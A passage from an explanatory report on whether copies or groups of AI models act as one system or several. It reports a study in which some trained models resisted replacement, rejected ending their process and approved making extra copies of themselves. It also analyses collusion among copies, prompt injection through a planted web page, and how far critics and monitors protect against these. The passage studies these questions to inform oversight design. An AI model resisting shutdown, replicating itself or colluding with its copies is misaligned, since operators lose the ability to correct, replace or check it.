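| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| This running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

These results suggest a trade-off. A designer who wants copies to treat each other as strangers might train each to identify with its own process. But models trained this way were the least willing to be replaced, and they rejected a proposal to end their process 52 percentage points more often than models without this training. Models trained to identify with something copyable accepted shutdown more easily if a copy survived. They also approved making an extra copy of themselves in 42–53% of cases, compared with 15% without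 the training, even though the copy didn't help with the task.

The models only answered multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version once. They did not test whether a model that calls a copy "me" would also hide that copy's mistakes. Such a test would give more direct evidence about whether one copy can check another.

### Several systems for one purpose, one for another

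The table applies the six tests to the cases described so far and to a team of copies that work in parallel and exchange text. Some entries are judgements because nobody has measured them.

| Case | Shared weights | Training crosses the boundary | Interaction | Common objective | Choices vary together | One part can be stopped or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated oracles | Not if they differ by design | No | None | Separate rewards | Possibly, by reasoning about each other | Yes |
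| Specialised services | Often one base model | Not by design | Defined channels | Separate tasks | More if they share a base model | Yes |
| Superintelligent proposers and critics | Not in a varied group | No | A few limited channels | Opposed in training, perhaps not in fact | Disputed | Yes |
| Models from different developers | Usually not | Sometimes, through each other's output | None | Same task | More than chance predicts | Yes |
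| CaMeL's planner and reader | Often | No | Narrow and checked | Same request | Probably, on one model | Yes |
| Star of specialists | Yes | No | Text through an orchestrator | Same request | Probably | Specialists, but not the orchestrator |
| Models joined by a trained vector link | Sometimes | Yes, at least into the link | Often strong | Same final answer | The sender's state can shift the receiver's choice | Only with a new link |
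| Compartments in one model | Parts of one network | Partly, despite masking | Strong | Same training loss | Hard to separate | Can be switched off |
| Copies of one model in a team | Yes | Not while they work | Text | Same learned goals | Very often | Yes |

The team of copies gives the most mixed result. Suppose five copies each work on part of a job, and one reads a web page with a planted instruction. If that copy has not yet passed the instruction on, the operator can replace it with a fresh one while the other four keep working. The copies therefore count as five systems when the aim is to contain a fault that begins in a single run.

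Copies of the same model are much closer to one system when the risk is collusion. If five of the independent critics in the earlier example each had an 80% chance of going along with a lie, all five would do so about 33% of the time. Five copies that always choose alike would all do so 80% of the time, so using five gives no more protection than using one. Replacing one copy with another does not help, because they share the weights that produce the tendency.

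The opposite combination also occurs, for example when two rival firms run trading programs that have different weights and opposed goals but react to each other within milliseconds. The programs have little reason to help each other, but a mistaken sale by one can trigger sales by the other before anyone steps in. An engineer who wants to prevent a crash should therefore analyse them as one system. A forced pause between trades would help prevent a crash, but it would do little to prevent collusion among the five copies. For that, the operator would need to replace some of the copies with a different model.
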